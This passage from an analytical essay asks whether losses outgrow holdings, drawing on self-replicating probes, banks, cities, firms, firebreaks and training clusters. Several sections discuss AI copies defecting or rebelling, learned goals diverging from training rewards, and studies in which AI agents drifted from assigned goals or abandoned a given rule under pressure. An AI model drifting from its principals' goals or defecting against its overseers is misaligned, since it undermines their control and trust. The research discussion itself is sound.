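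Wiley also compares the probes with the human body, whose cells divide about 10,000 trillion times in a lifetime. That is 100,000 times as many copies as the probes would need, yet many people never get a malignant cancer. He concludes that the galaxy's risk should be about 1/100,000 of one person's, even if the engineers do no better than evolution. The comparison is encouraging about the number of copies, but it is weak evidence about probes because it assumes that copying a probe is as reliable as copying a cell. A body's cells also live close together and share an immune system, while a mutated probe might be light years from anything that could stop it.

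Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, replies that Sagan and Newman's objection applies only to probes whose instructions are unusually crude, such as to reproduce forever, or mutate too easily. He sees no fundamental barrier to preventing such mutations. He cites Wiley for this, so the two are not independent sources.

Better protection uses resources, and the amount needed may rise with size. Finnveden and colleagues cite a result about computers built from unreliable parts. The hardware needed to keep the overall error rate constant grows in proportion to log w, where w is the number of operations, because a little more redundancy makes errors much rarer. Suppose that protecting a holding against even one runaway takes 1 per cent of each unit's original value for every doubling of the holding. The best size is then about 5 × 10²⁹ units. The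 1 per cent is invented, but almost any modest figure gives an enormous best size. So the danger of a runaway could keep the best size small for an agent that can't improve its copying, but hardly limit an agent that can.

### Mutants that eat the originals

Some writers have suggested that mutated probes might stop exploring and feed on the others, which could explain why we have not seen any probes. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, tested this idea with a version of the equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. If there are x originals and y mutants, the number of originals changes at a rate of

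(α − B − βy)x,

where α is the rate at which originals reproduce, B is the rate at which they turn into mutants, and β measures how effectively each mutant consumes them. The originals therefore decline whenever there are more than (α − B)/β mutants. The number of originals does not appear in that threshold, so having more of them gives no protection.

In an earlier model, the mutants could eat only originals, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles. Chen and colleagues let the mutants also use asteroids and other raw material, as the originals do. The mutants then keep multiplying even when originals are scarce, and eventually drive them to extinction, even if the mutation occurs only once.

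The total number of probes still grows about as fast as it would without mutation. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that mutants cannot explain the absence of probes. But an agent that wanted its probes to make paperclips would lose everything even as the number of probes kept rising.

The difference affects Chen and colleagues' advice to engineers. They recommend against a "kill code" that stops a probe from gathering resources when it no longer recognizes others as its own kind. A faulty kill code might produce mutants that can live only on originals, and the total number of probes would then stop growing exponentially. But an agent that cares what its probes do should prefer that outcome, because some originals survive in the cyclical model.

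The equations also assume that every mutant can reach every original. Wiley doubts that mutants could catch the original probes, which travel outwards in all directions at top speed and stop only to reproduce. Mutants have to stop and reproduce too, so a mutation that starts inside the expanding region would spread behind the frontier without overtaking it. This protects the outermost probes more than the factories they leave behind, and the frontier cannot keep moving forever because a galaxy is finite.

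### Defectors that attack

When copies turn against the rest of an agent's holdings, the damage depends on how many defect and how much each can destroy. Suppose an agent has n copies, and each defects with probability q and destroys h other units before anyone stops it. Each defection loses the agent 1 + h units, counting the defector itself. If the defectors destroy different units, the expected loss is q(1 + h)n, so the expected loss per copy is the same however many copies the agent has.

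Now suppose that each defector can reach everything and destroys a fraction f of it. An agent with twice as many copies has twice as many defectors on average, and each of them destroys twice as much. While the losses are small, they grow as qfn². The surviving fraction is about (1 − qf)^n, which gives a best size of

1/(qf).

If one copy in a thousand defects and each defector destroys a thousandth of the holding, the best size is about a million copies. Halving either the defection rate or the share each defector destroys doubles the best size. An agent could therefore increase its best size by making its copies more loyal or giving each less power over the others.

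If an attack succeeds only when a certain share of the copies join in, a large holding can be safer than a small one. Suppose that a rebellion needs a tenth of all copies, and that each copy decides independently and has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to rebel. Among 20 copies, the rebellion needs two, and at least two are willing 1.7 per cent of the time. Among 1,000 copies, it needs 100, which practically never happens because only 10 are willing on average.

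Copies of one system may not decide independently, because the same flaw or argument can affect them all. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of defecting and they always make the same choice, the chance that they all defect is 1 per cent however many there are, and the expected loss is proportional to holdings. An owner therefore can't count on defectors being few and scattered.

### Reasons not to build a stronger subordinate

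An agent that understood these dangers might refuse to create certain subagents. The economist Joshua Gans makes this argument in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. If the paper's paperclip-making AI can gain power by its own efforts, it keeps investing in power until nobody is stronger. Gans then supposes that it can gain power only by switching on a second AI that specializes in accumulating power.

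The specialist is stronger than its maker, so it would take its maker's resources along with everyone else's, and paperclip production would stop. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches the specialist on. It gets its materials by trade instead, and it can still build AIs that do research, because they have no power to seize anything.

Gans thinks it would not work for the paperclip AI to order the specialist to hand over whatever it wins. The specialist could never be certain that it had finished its job, and switching itself off would be irreversible, so it would stay on and keep using resources to become more powerful. He accepts that this argument fails if an AI can improve itself and still hold itself to its original goal. The paperclip AI would then go back to accumulating power.

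Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, calls these assumptions contestable and tries to do without them. His paperclip AI considers building a more capable successor and training it with the same rewards. But an AI may learn a different goal from the one its rewards were meant to teach. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with plenty of keys, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. The paperclip AI might likewise have learned to value bending metal, while its successor learned to value casting it. Each would then want the metal for itself, and the successor would be better at getting it.

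Salib concludes that an AI able to improve itself would usually wait to do so until it had solved the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI the goals its maker intends. He expects it to recognize the danger early, because recognizing it takes less skill than improving an AI, and improving an AI takes less skill than aligning one. The restraint might be temporary, because an AI that had solved the problem could improve itself safely.

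Exact copies are a different case, because a copy starts with the same learned goals as the original and is no more capable. Salib sees two remaining dangers. Large groups often behave in ways that none of their members intended, as companies and governments do. More seriously, a goal may refer to the agent that holds it. If an AI wants to maximize the metal that it bends itself, its copy will want to maximize the metal that the copy bends, so the two are rivals from the start. Salib thinks such goals are likely, because training usually rewards an AI for its own actions. Finnveden and colleagues make a similar point about digital copies of a human brain, each of which would care about its own happiness.

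These arguments give an agent reason to limit one kind of holding, subordinates at least as capable as itself, but not much reason to limit its holdings in general. Limiting such subordinates could still slow an agent down a great deal if it needed them to acquire or manage everything else. Gans's paperclip AI would accept a free factory, provided that no stronger AI came with it. An AI that cares only about the metal it bends itself may not want even one copy of itself, but could want all the metal there is.

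### Keeping copies loyal as they learn

An exact copy of an agent may still drift from the original. A copy that manages a factory has to learn about its surroundings to run it well, and error correction does not stop what it learns from changing its goals. Finnveden and colleagues point out that human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. If an AI's values are too, it might process every experience correctly and still end up with different goals.

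Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies for keeping an institution's AI systems loyal. The institution could often reset each system to a state that it has tested thoroughly. Systems that have learned less could supervise those that have learned more. For an important decision, the institution could start fresh copies of the original, give each a different summary of the situation and let them discuss it. It could also forbid whole lines of thought, such as new philosophy, that might change a system's mind. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that such an institution could practically eliminate drift from within, assuming it could align AI systems of roughly human ability in the first place.

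Most of these measures would use about the same resources per copy however many copies there were, so they would act like upkeep and would not limit the agent's size by themselves. Distance is a harder problem. Finnveden and colleagues prefer copies that defer to a central interpretation of the institution's goals, because separate interpretations could diverge and lead to conflict, but a manager eight light years from the centre would have to wait 16 years for an answer.

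A reset also removes what the copy knew about its work, so it may have to read its predecessor's records to catch up. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that reading such records can bring the drift back. They put AI agents in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them to maximize profit, while messages from outsiders urged them to protect the environment instead. A drift score ran from 0, when all the money was in stocks that served the goal, to 1, when none of it was. Each model did ten runs of 30 rounds, and all except GPT-4o-mini stayed at or very near 0.

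Menon and colleagues then gave the other models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had them continue it for ten more rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting seemed to identify the right goal but often failed to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

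A model's own history can have a similar effect. In another test, the experimenters rewrote the original instructions after 15 rounds to change the goal from profit to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Correcting a copy's instructions but leaving its history in place may therefore not change its behavior.

Some of this inherited drift may not be a change of goals. In a related test, several models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. The effect was also weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of others. Only Qwen3-235B stayed noticeably off course there after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. Since every model in the main test continued the same record, the results do not show how far drift would spread through a large group.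 That would depend on how many copies read each record. If all the copies shared one record, a single drifted copy could influence more of the others as the holding grew.

If each of five copies has an independent 10 per cent chance of having drifted, a majority has drifted less than 1 per cent of the time, so a vote among them will usually be sound. But voting, like keeping backups, doesn't help if all the copies drift for the same reason. Finnveden and colleagues therefore recommend voting only against drift that is effectively random.

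AI models seem more likely to drift towards values they already hold. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents a rule to follow through 12 tasks, along with code comments that argued for breaking it. When the rule was to save time by skipping a security check, GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in every run. When the rule instead required the check and the comments argued for speed, the model rarely drifted. The direction of drift differed between models. Grok Code Fast 1, for example, gave up privacy protections under pressure.

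Here the model disobeyed its rule by drifting towards better security, which many owners would welcome. Ten copies of GPT-5 mini would all have voted for the change. Resetting the model after each task might have worked better than a vote, because it followed the rule at first, though the comments left in the code might have been enough to make a fresh copy drift too.

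## Measured losses in banks, cities and firms

Fire, contagion and defection show how loss could outgrow holdings, but only records of real losses can show whether it does. Researchers often summarize such records with a *scaling exponent*. If loss follows the curve L = an^k, then

log L = log a + k log n,

so a graph of log loss against log size is a straight line with slope k. To estimate k, a researcher plots a point for each bank or city and finds the line that fits best. A slope of 1 means that loss is proportional, and a slope above 1 means that it is superlinear.

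With an exponent of 1.15, a holding ten times as large loses about 14 times as much (10^1.15), so its loss per unit is 41 per cent higher. A holding a hundred times as large loses about 200 times as much, so its loss per unit is about double.

A loss exponent k of 1.15 is not by itself a reason to stop growing. The marginal loss is k times the average loss per unit, so an owner who loses 1 per cent of each unit on average loses only 1.15 per cent of a unit by adding another. That owner is still far below the best size, where the average loss is 1/k, or 87 per cent of each unit. Whether to keep growing therefore depends as much on the average loss as on the exponent.

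### Operational losses at large banks

Banks keep unusually good records of their *operational losses*, which come from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events, and include fraud, computer breakdowns and legal settlements. In *Are the Largest Banking Organizations Operationally More Risky?*, Curti, Frame and Mihov (2020) analysed confidential reports to the Federal Reserve from 38 US banking groups with assets of $50 billion to $2.5 trillion. The reports cover 299,673 losses of at least $20,000 each between 2001 and 2016.

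Curti and colleagues found an exponent of 1.157 after adjusting for each bank's lines of business, past losses, loan losses and capital. They tested only whether this exponent differs from zero, not whether it exceeds 1, so losses per dollar are better evidence of superlinearity. Banks in the smallest third lost an average of $124 a quarter per $1 million of assets, those in the middle third $217 and those in the largest third $445. Loss per dollar also rose significantly with size after the same adjustments. The published version, Curti, Frame and Mihov (2022), covers 34 banks and reaches the same conclusion.

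The largest third of banks lost 3.6 times as much per dollar as the smallest third, a wider gap than an exponent of 1.157 implies. At that exponent, a bank with $2.5 trillion would lose only 85 per cent more per dollar than one with $50 billion, a fiftieth of its size. The adjustments may explain some of the difference, since large banks do different kinds of business. The use of logarithms may explain more, because a line fitted to log losses follows the typical quarter, whereas a risk-neutral owner cares about the average, which includes the disasters.

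Curti and colleagues counted the most extreme 0.1 per cent of losses, measured as a share of the bank's own assets, and found that larger banks had more of them. One of their estimates implies that a bank ten times as large has about 1.8 times as many. They also simulated each bank's quarterly losses and fitted a quadratic curve to the results. On that curve, a tenfold increase in assets, from $250 billion to $2.5 trillion, multiplies the median quarter's loss by 17 and the loss in the worst quarter out of a hundred by 47.

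Nearly all of the rise in operational losses per dollar of assets at larger banks came from failures to meet obligations to clients, faulty products and improper business practices, which accounted for 80 per cent of all losses. Some of these losses are penalties, so they may reflect how courts and regulators treat large banks as well as how often those banks misbehave. Losses from system failures also rose per dollar of assets, but they made up only 0.5 per cent of the total. Losses from fraud, workplace claims, property damage and mistakes in processing transactions showed no significant rise.

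### Why large banks might lose more

Curti and colleagues propose two causes. A bank with many subsidiaries and lines of business is harder to supervise, and a bank that expects a government rescue has less reason to be careful. The researchers later added innovation as a third cause. Banks with more subsidiaries, or with closer ties to other financial firms, did lose more per dollar. But the 2020 version tested these measures in place of size rather than alongside it, so the tests cannot show whether a large but simple bank would have the same problem.

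Fast growth could also cause losses. *Haste Makes Waste* found that US banks that expanded faster had significantly higher operational losses, so a bank that grew slowly to the same size might lose less. Growing by takeover can also bring in old liabilities. JPMorgan Chase took over Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual in 2008 and later paid over $13 billion in settlements over risky mortgages that the two firms had sold before the financial crisis.

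Curti and colleagues tried to rule out hidden differences between banks by predicting each bank's size from the losses or staff numbers of the three banks closest to it in size. This method is not very convincing, because anything large banks have in common would also affect those three banks.

Those mortgage settlements equal about 5 per cent of the 38 banks' total losses over sixteen years. The average quarterly loss was $200 million, but the median was under $12 million. Because a few events affect the estimated averages this much, one more settlement could noticeably change them.

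Rare, enormous losses can produce an exponent above 1 even when the units don't affect one another. If each unit independently suffers one loss, and the chance of a loss larger than x is proportional to x^(−0.87), the typical total for n units grows roughly as n^1.15, because a larger holding has more chances to suffer a gigantic loss. If each loss has an upper limit, the true average is still proportional to n. This is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because average losses differ widely between small and large banks, but an exponent of 1.157 would not rule it out.

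### Would a bank gain by staying smaller?

The average bank in the largest third lost $445 per $1 million of assets each quarter, or about $1,780 a year. Suppose it makes a yearly profit of $10,000 per $1 million after these losses, a 1 per cent return, roughly normal for a US bank. Each $1 million then brings in $11,780 before operational losses. The table shows how far the bank could grow before the marginal loss reached that amount, if its other income and costs stayed in proportion to its assets.

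| Exponent | Basis | Yearly loss from adding $1 million | Growth before the marginal loss reaches $11,780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.157 | Line fitted to log losses | $2,060 | 67,000-fold |
| 1.33 | Lowest exponent that could produce the gap between thirds | $2,370 | 130-fold |
| 1.67 | Simulated worst quarter in a hundred | $2,970 | 8-fold |

In every row the marginal loss is far below the marginal value, so the bank gains by growing. In the first row, the best size is far larger than any bank could reach. The estimate in the last row is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes average losses grow as fast as the worst ones. If that estimate were right, it would matter, because the four largest US banks more than tripled in size between 2000 and 2016.

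The sample also leaves out the worst outcome, bank failure, because all 38 banks had survived long enough to take part in the Federal Reserve's 2017 stress tests. Suppose the owners have $100,000 of their own money in each $1 million of assets, and their bank has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing in any year. Collapse then costs them an average of $1,000 a year per $1 million. If the chance of collapse rises in proportion to size, as in the burning workshop, the marginal cost is $2,000. Adding this would roughly double the marginal loss in the first row, but it would not appear in the records of banks that survived.

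Income may also grow faster than assets. Many studies have found economies of scale even at the largest banks. Earlier research at the Federal Reserve had found none "beyond a modest size", according to its former chairman Alan Greenspan, quoted in *The Future of Large Internationally Active Banks* (2015). If the later studies are right, v rises with n, and the best size is larger or doesn't exist.

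However, investors do not seem to value the largest banks more highly. Curti and colleagues cite several studies in which larger banks have a lower market value relative to their assets or to the accounting value of their shares. They suggest that operational losses may cancel some of the savings. Growth can still add value when this ratio falls. Suppose a bank's shares have an accounting value of 100 and a market value of 120, a surplus of 20. If the accounting value doubles and the ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.15, the surplus rises to 30. If the ratio falls to 1.05, the surplus drops to 10, and shareholders would have been better off had the bank stayed small. These studies also compare different banks, so they do not show what would happen to a particular bank if it grew.

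### A capital charge that rises with size

International banking rules require larger banks to hold more capital relative to their size against operational losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised approach* bases this requirement on a "business indicator", which combines a bank's interest, service and financial business, averaged over three years. The bank must hold capital equal to 12 per cent of the first €1 billion of this indicator, 15 per cent of the next €29 billion and 18 per cent of anything above €30 billion.

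A bank with an indicator of €10 billion therefore starts with a requirement of €1.47 billion. A bank with an indicator of €100 billion starts with €17.07 billion, which is 11.6 times as much and corresponds to an exponent of about 1.06. The rate stops rising at 18 per cent, so the exponent approaches 1 for still larger banks.

A multiplier then adjusts the requirement for the bank's own loss record, though national supervisors may switch it off. It equals one when 15 times the bank's average annual loss matches the starting figure. Dividing the three rates by 15 gives the implied normal annual loss, which is 0.8 cents for each extra euro of the indicator at small banks, 1 cent at medium-sized ones and 1.2 cents at the largest.

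These steps show that regulators expect larger banks to need more protection per euro of business. They are not independent measurements of loss, and capital is meant to cover unusually bad years. The steps also do not create a best size, because a bank still gains by expanding if the extra business earns more than the extra capital costs. If investors want a 10 per cent annual return on that capital, the top rate costs a bank 1.8 cents a year for each extra euro of the indicator.

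The US version is still pending. According to EY's *US Basel III Proposal* (2026), the regulators' March 2026 proposal keeps a charge that rises with size but replaces the multiplier with a direct addition for recent losses. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize its rules at the start of December.

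### Crime, disease and wages in cities

Cities vary more in size than large banks do. In 2007 the physicist Luís Bettencourt and colleagues estimated exponents for many features of cities, using population as the measure of size. The figures below are for US cities, except the one for road surface, which is for German cities.

| Quantity | Exponent | Amount in a city ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
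| New AIDS cases | 1.23 | 17 times |
| Serious crimes | 1.16 | 14.5 times |
| Total wages | 1.12 | 13.2 times |
| Road surface | 0.83 | 6.8 times |
| Petrol stations | 0.77 | 5.9 times |

Infrastructure grows more slowly than population because people can share it. Scientific American's *If You Can Make it There…* gives the example of petrol stations, which each serve more customers in a larger city. Crime, disease, wages and inventions all grow faster than population, which Bettencourt and colleagues attributed to the greater number of contacts between people in large cities.

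If crime and wages both outgrow population, the cost of crime catches up with wages very slowly. Suppose crime costs a city of 100,000 people 5 per cent of its wages, and this cost rises in proportion to the number of crimes. Crime would then cost a city of 10 million 6 per cent of its wages. The extra crime would cancel the extra wages only in a city about 10³² times as large as the first. The statistical ranges for the two exponents also overlap, so crime may not outgrow wages at all. Large cities also have drawbacks besides crime and disease, and high rents or long commutes could stop people moving there much sooner.

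Later researchers questioned the exponents. In 2015 Elsa Arcaute and colleagues used population density and commuting to redraw the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in many ways. Most quantities were roughly proportional to population wherever the boundaries lay, but the exponents of the others varied considerably with the boundaries. For example, a narrow boundary can exaggerate a city's crime rate by counting crimes against commuters while leaving the commuters out of the population. Measuring how an agent's losses grow similarly requires deciding which losses and which units belong to the same holding.

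The shape of the curve is uncertain too. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, reanalysed the income and output of US cities in 2011 and found that the data could not distinguish a power law from other curves, such as logarithmic growth. He also pointed out that totals make the fit look better than it is, because a large city has more of almost everything, so its total income will follow its population closely even if population is a poor predictor of income per person. Likewise, size and the other factors in the bank study by Curti and colleagues explained 73 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of total losses, but only 18 per cent of the variation in losses per dollar.

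In 2016 Jorge Leitão and colleagues fitted five statistical models to 15 datasets, mostly about cities. Whether a relationship counted as nonlinear often depended on the model's assumptions about random variation around the curve. An exponent such as 1.16 may therefore be less certain than its published range suggests. Even a correct exponent might not describe how a particular city changes as it grows, because it comes from comparing different cities at one time.

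### The spread of firm sizes

Firms do not cluster around one size, as we would expect if loss, coordination and other costs gave every firm the same best size. In 2001 the economist Robert Axtell reported, from US Census data on all firms with employees in 1997, that the number of firms with at least s employees falls roughly in proportion to s^(−1.06). For every firm with at least 1,000 employees, there are about 11 with at least 100 and about 130 with at least 10. The pattern holds from the smallest firms to those with hundreds of thousands of employees, with no cluster at any size in between.

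This is good evidence against a single best size for all firms, but each firm could still have its own. If loss grows only slightly faster than holdings, two firms with slightly different skill at avoiding losses could have very different best sizes. If loss grows with the square of holdings, a range of firm sizes as wide as the one Axtell found would require enormous differences between firms.

Firms could also produce the same pattern even if none of them had a best size. If growth rates vary at random and do not depend on size, and something keeps the smallest firms from shrinking away, their sizes settle into this kind of distribution. A snapshot of firm sizes cannot distinguish the two explanations and, like the sample of banks, leaves out the firms that grew too large and failed. To find out whether marginal loss had exceeded marginal value, a researcher would have to follow firms as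 they grew, include those that collapsed, and measure how each addition changed the firm's total value.

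## Dividing holdings into separate compartments

The workshop that burns down whenever a machine catches fire had a best size of about 100 machines, but that limit applied to a single building. Suppose the owner instead keeps ten machines in each of several buildings, too far apart for fire to spread between them. If each machine has a 1 per cent chance of catching fire in a year, each building loses an average of 0.96 machines a year. A hundred buildings therefore lose an average of 96 of their 1,000 machines, whereas a single building holding all 1,000 would almost certainly burn down. A thousand buildings lose an average of 960 of their 10,000 machines.

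Each building is a *compartment*, a group of units separated from the rest so that a failure inside it stays inside. If an agent keeps n units in compartments of m units each, it has n/m compartments, each with an expected loss of L(m). The total is

(n/m)L(m).

Adding another compartment of the same size leaves the expected loss from each compartment, L(m), unchanged, however steeply loss rises inside a compartment. Doubling the holdings this way doubles both the number of compartments and the total expected loss. A flaw that every compartment shares, such as the same faulty lock, makes total losses vary more but doesn't raise their average, as long as each compartment is no more likely to fail than before. Separation therefore makes a superlinear loss proportional again. The all-or-nothing result also applies again, because if one compartment brings in more than it costs, so does the next.

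The social scientist Herbert Simon made a similar point about work in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), using a parable of two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Their watches have about 1,000 parts each, and phone calls keep interrupting them. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only his work on the current subassembly.

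Simon estimated that if each part carries a 1 per cent chance of interruption, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. The estimate leaves out the work in Hora's successful attempts, and including it lowers the ratio to about 2,000. The gap also widens with size. A watch with a million parts would take Hora about a thousand times as long as one with 1,000 parts, but Tempus would in practice never finish it.

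### The best size for a compartment

If walls were free, the agent could put every unit in a compartment of its own. To see what happens when they are not, take the earlier worked example, where each unit is worth 1 and

L(n) = 0.01n + bn²,

with b equal to one millionth. Undivided, this agent did best with 495,000 units and a net value of about 245,000. Now suppose it can wall off a compartment for 100. For each unit, spread inside the compartment costs bm and the wall costs 100/m, which together come to

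bm + 100/m.

The first term rises with m and the second falls, and their sum is smallest where they are equal, at

m = √(100/b) = 10,000.

Each term is then 0.01, so separation and internal spread together reduce the net value by 0.02 per unit. Ordinary breakage reduces it by another 0.01, leaving 0.97 per unit at any total size. An agent with a million units in 100 compartments nets 970,000. If the units were undivided, the expected loss would exceed their value.

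The agent does not need to get the size exactly right. Compartments of 5,000 or 20,000 units would still net 0.965 per unit. If a wall cost 10,000 instead of 100, the best compartment would have 100,000 units and net 0.79 per unit. Adding compartments is worthwhile unless a wall costs more than about 245,000, the most a single compartment can earn, so below that price the agent again wants unlimited holdings.

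### Leaks

Real walls may not stop everything. Suppose that a wall removes all but a thousandth of the danger that units on either side pose to each other, and that this remainder connects every compartment with every other. The leaks then cost about 0.001bn² in total, and the net value is

0.97n − 0.001bn².

It peaks at 0.97/(0.002b), or 485 million units, so there is a best size again, though it is roughly a thousand times larger than before. With a million units, an agent would lose only about 1,000 of them to leaks and might not notice, but at the best size it would lose nearly half its holdings that way. To keep growing without limit, the agent would have to halve the leak every time it doubled in size.

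If a leak reaches only a fixed number of neighbours, the loss it adds per unit does not grow with the total. For example, if the same thousandth gets through to the six nearest compartments and no further, the net value per unit falls by 0.00006, from 0.97 to 0.96994. Even if leaks spread beyond those neighbours, the added loss per unit stays limited however many compartments there are, as long as each stricken compartment brings down fewer than one other on average.

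How fast failures spread between compartments also matters. Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if its parts interact weakly but not negligibly. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room settles at its own temperature within hours, but the whole building takes several days to reach a nearly uniform temperature. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on only their aggregate behavior in the long run.

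A leaky wall therefore only delays the spread of a failure, unless someone clears up the failure first. If a failure takes 100 days on average to escape from a compartment and the owner takes ten days to clear it up, each affected compartment passes the failure to about 0.1 others. The average outbreak then ruins about 1.1 compartments instead of one.

Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were far more common in nature than systems whose parts all affect one another about equally. If he was right, many holdings are already roughly divided into compartments, and the bn² term, which applies when every unit can endanger every other, may describe few of them.

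### Firebreaks

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, compare a divided holding with an undivided one in a simulated forest. Each site on a square grid either holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands on the grid, and if it hits a tree, it burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of sites that still hold a tree afterwards.

If the owner plants at random, the yield rises to a maximum when trees cover about 59 per cent of a large grid. Beyond that density, a single connected cluster spans the forest and the yield falls. At 80 per cent, nearly every tree belongs to the cluster, so the yield is only about 16 per cent.

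An owner who chooses where to plant can do much better. Carlson and Doyle added trees one at a time, always where the next tree would most increase the expected yield. This produced compact blocks of trees surrounded by firebreaks of empty sites, with a yield above 90 per cent on a 32 by 32 grid. The blocks were small where sparks were likely to land and large where sparks were rare. Even this forest has a best density, because the last trees can only go into the firebreaks. That density limits how many trees an owner should plant on a given piece of land, but an owner with more land could plant more blocks.

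*Highly optimized tolerance and power laws in dense and sparse resource regimes* criticizes the model because firebreaks take up almost none of the land on a very large grid. This happens because the model assumes just one spark, whatever the forest's size. If there is one spark per million sites, and a firebreak one site wide can stop a fire, the best blocks are 100 trees across. Firebreaks then take up about 2 per cent of the land and fires burn about 1 per cent of the trees, whatever the size of the forest. With that correction, the model gives the same result as the formula, which is that separation uses up a significant amount of resources, but only in proportion to holdings.

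The planned forest is fragile in ways that a random one is not. A tree growing in a firebreak lets fire through to the next block. If the owner planned for sparks in one area but they fall evenly, large fires become more common than small ones. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers often accept less than the maximum yield for a design that tolerates such errors.

### Training clusters that confine a failure

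Training clusters are a good place to test separation because one failure normally stops every machine. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Google that divides the chips into groups. Each group trains its own copy of the model on its own data. A central synchronizer collects pieces of the copies, merges them and sends the result back, without waiting for groups that have failed.

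They simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average and measured the share of each cluster's capacity that went to useful work. The divided clusters in the table have about 150,000 chips per group.

| Chips | Useful share, undivided | Number of groups | Useful share, divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 1 | 88% |
| 300,000 | 80% | 2 | 88% |
| 600,000 | 69% | 4 | 89% |
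| 1,200,000 | 58% | 8 | 88% |
| 2,400,000 | 40% | 16 | 86% |

The undivided cluster's share falls by more than half, while the divided cluster's barely changes. Douillard and colleagues draw from this the rule of thumb that a system with M groups does as well as a single group with 1/M as many chips. This rule expresses the formula (n/m)L(m) in engineering terms.

The largest cluster did the most work even when it was undivided, so there was no smaller best size for separation to remove. But separation made further growth far more productive. Growing from 1.2 million to 2.4 million chips added as much work as about 260,000 uninterrupted chips would do if the cluster was undivided, and about a million if it was divided.

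The failures were simulated, and the real training runs used only thousands of chips. In those runs, models trained on the divided system scored about as well as models trained the ordinary way, even when chips failed as often as they would in a cluster of 1.2 million.

At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues tested groups on a much larger scale, splitting 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192. Based on this test, they estimate that the cluster could work 80 per cent of the time instead of 44. With a failure every 18 minutes, the whole cluster stops for a total of three minutes while the other groups detect the failure and later readmit the repaired group, runs with 11 groups for seven minutes, and runs with all 12 for eight. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a similar design with groups of about 4,000 GPUs.

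The stops in the test itself totaled nearly five minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues traced 90 seconds of that to two faults they have since found ways to fix.

The three-minute stop after each failure halts every group, so the loss is not confined to the group that failed. If Meta doubled the number of groups, the missing group would still remove about 3 per cent of the cluster's capacity, but failures would come every nine minutes. Stops of the same length would then take up a third of the time instead of a sixth, and the working share would fall to about 63 per cent. Google's synchronizer avoids this problem by not waiting, but every group still depends on it, so Douillard and colleagues run it on separate, more reliable machines.

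### What separation costs

A wall also prevents compartments from sharing resources. The fleet of 10,000 cars mentioned earlier needed about 355 spares. If it were split into 100 fleets that could not share spares, each would need nine, or 900 in all. At Meta, every group has to hold the complete state of the model in memory. Small groups would lose less work in each failure, but they would have less memory for the same data. After trying different numbers of groups, Salpekar and colleagues settled on 10 to 20.

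Separate compartments are also harder to supervise. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance a year of developing a problem that only a visit would reveal. If the owner visits every year, about 0.5 per cent of compartments have such a problem at any time. If isolation makes visits so expensive that the owner comes only once every ten years, about 5 per cent do. Managers who seldom hear from the owner also have more time to drift from the owner's aims.

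The extra spares and missed faults lower the value of each unit, but they don't create a best size because they grow in proportion to holdings. If they applied to the worked example, they would reduce the net value per unit from 0.97 to about 0.87, and the agent would still want as many units as it could get.

Losing joint work can be more serious. If an agent's goal requires all its units to work as one, a second compartment doesn't raise the ceiling of 495,000 units. Most work probably falls between that and complete independence. Douillard and colleagues tested how loosely they could connect eight groups whose chips ran at different speeds. When the synchronizer waited for all eight groups, the model averaged 37.6 on tests with images, but the chips did useful work only 84 per cent of the time. When it went ahead as soon as any one group reported, no time was lost, but the score fell to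 25.7. Letting it wait briefly for more groups brought the score back to 37.0, still with no lost time. In this case, limited contact preserved nearly all the benefit of working together.

### Links that help and links that harm

Links can also make a compartment safer by giving it somewhere to send its excess load. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes. Each node had three links inside its own network and, with probability p, one more to the other network. Grains of sand, which stand for load, fall on random nodes. A node that receives more than it can hold topples and sends one grain to each neighbour, which may then topple too.

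Raising p from 0.001 to about 0.075 cut the chance of a cascade through more than half of one network by 70 per cent, because the other network absorbed some of the load. Beyond that point, large cascades became more common again, because more links let load flow back and allowed the system to hold more load. Brummitt and colleagues found the same initial benefit in a model of two real power grids in the south-eastern United States, which have 439 and 504 nodes and eight links between them.

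That level of connection is best for someone who owns one network and wants to avoid large cascades in it. Small cascades became more common as p rose, and the largest cascades across both networks together grew slightly. An agent that owned both networks would bear all of these losses.

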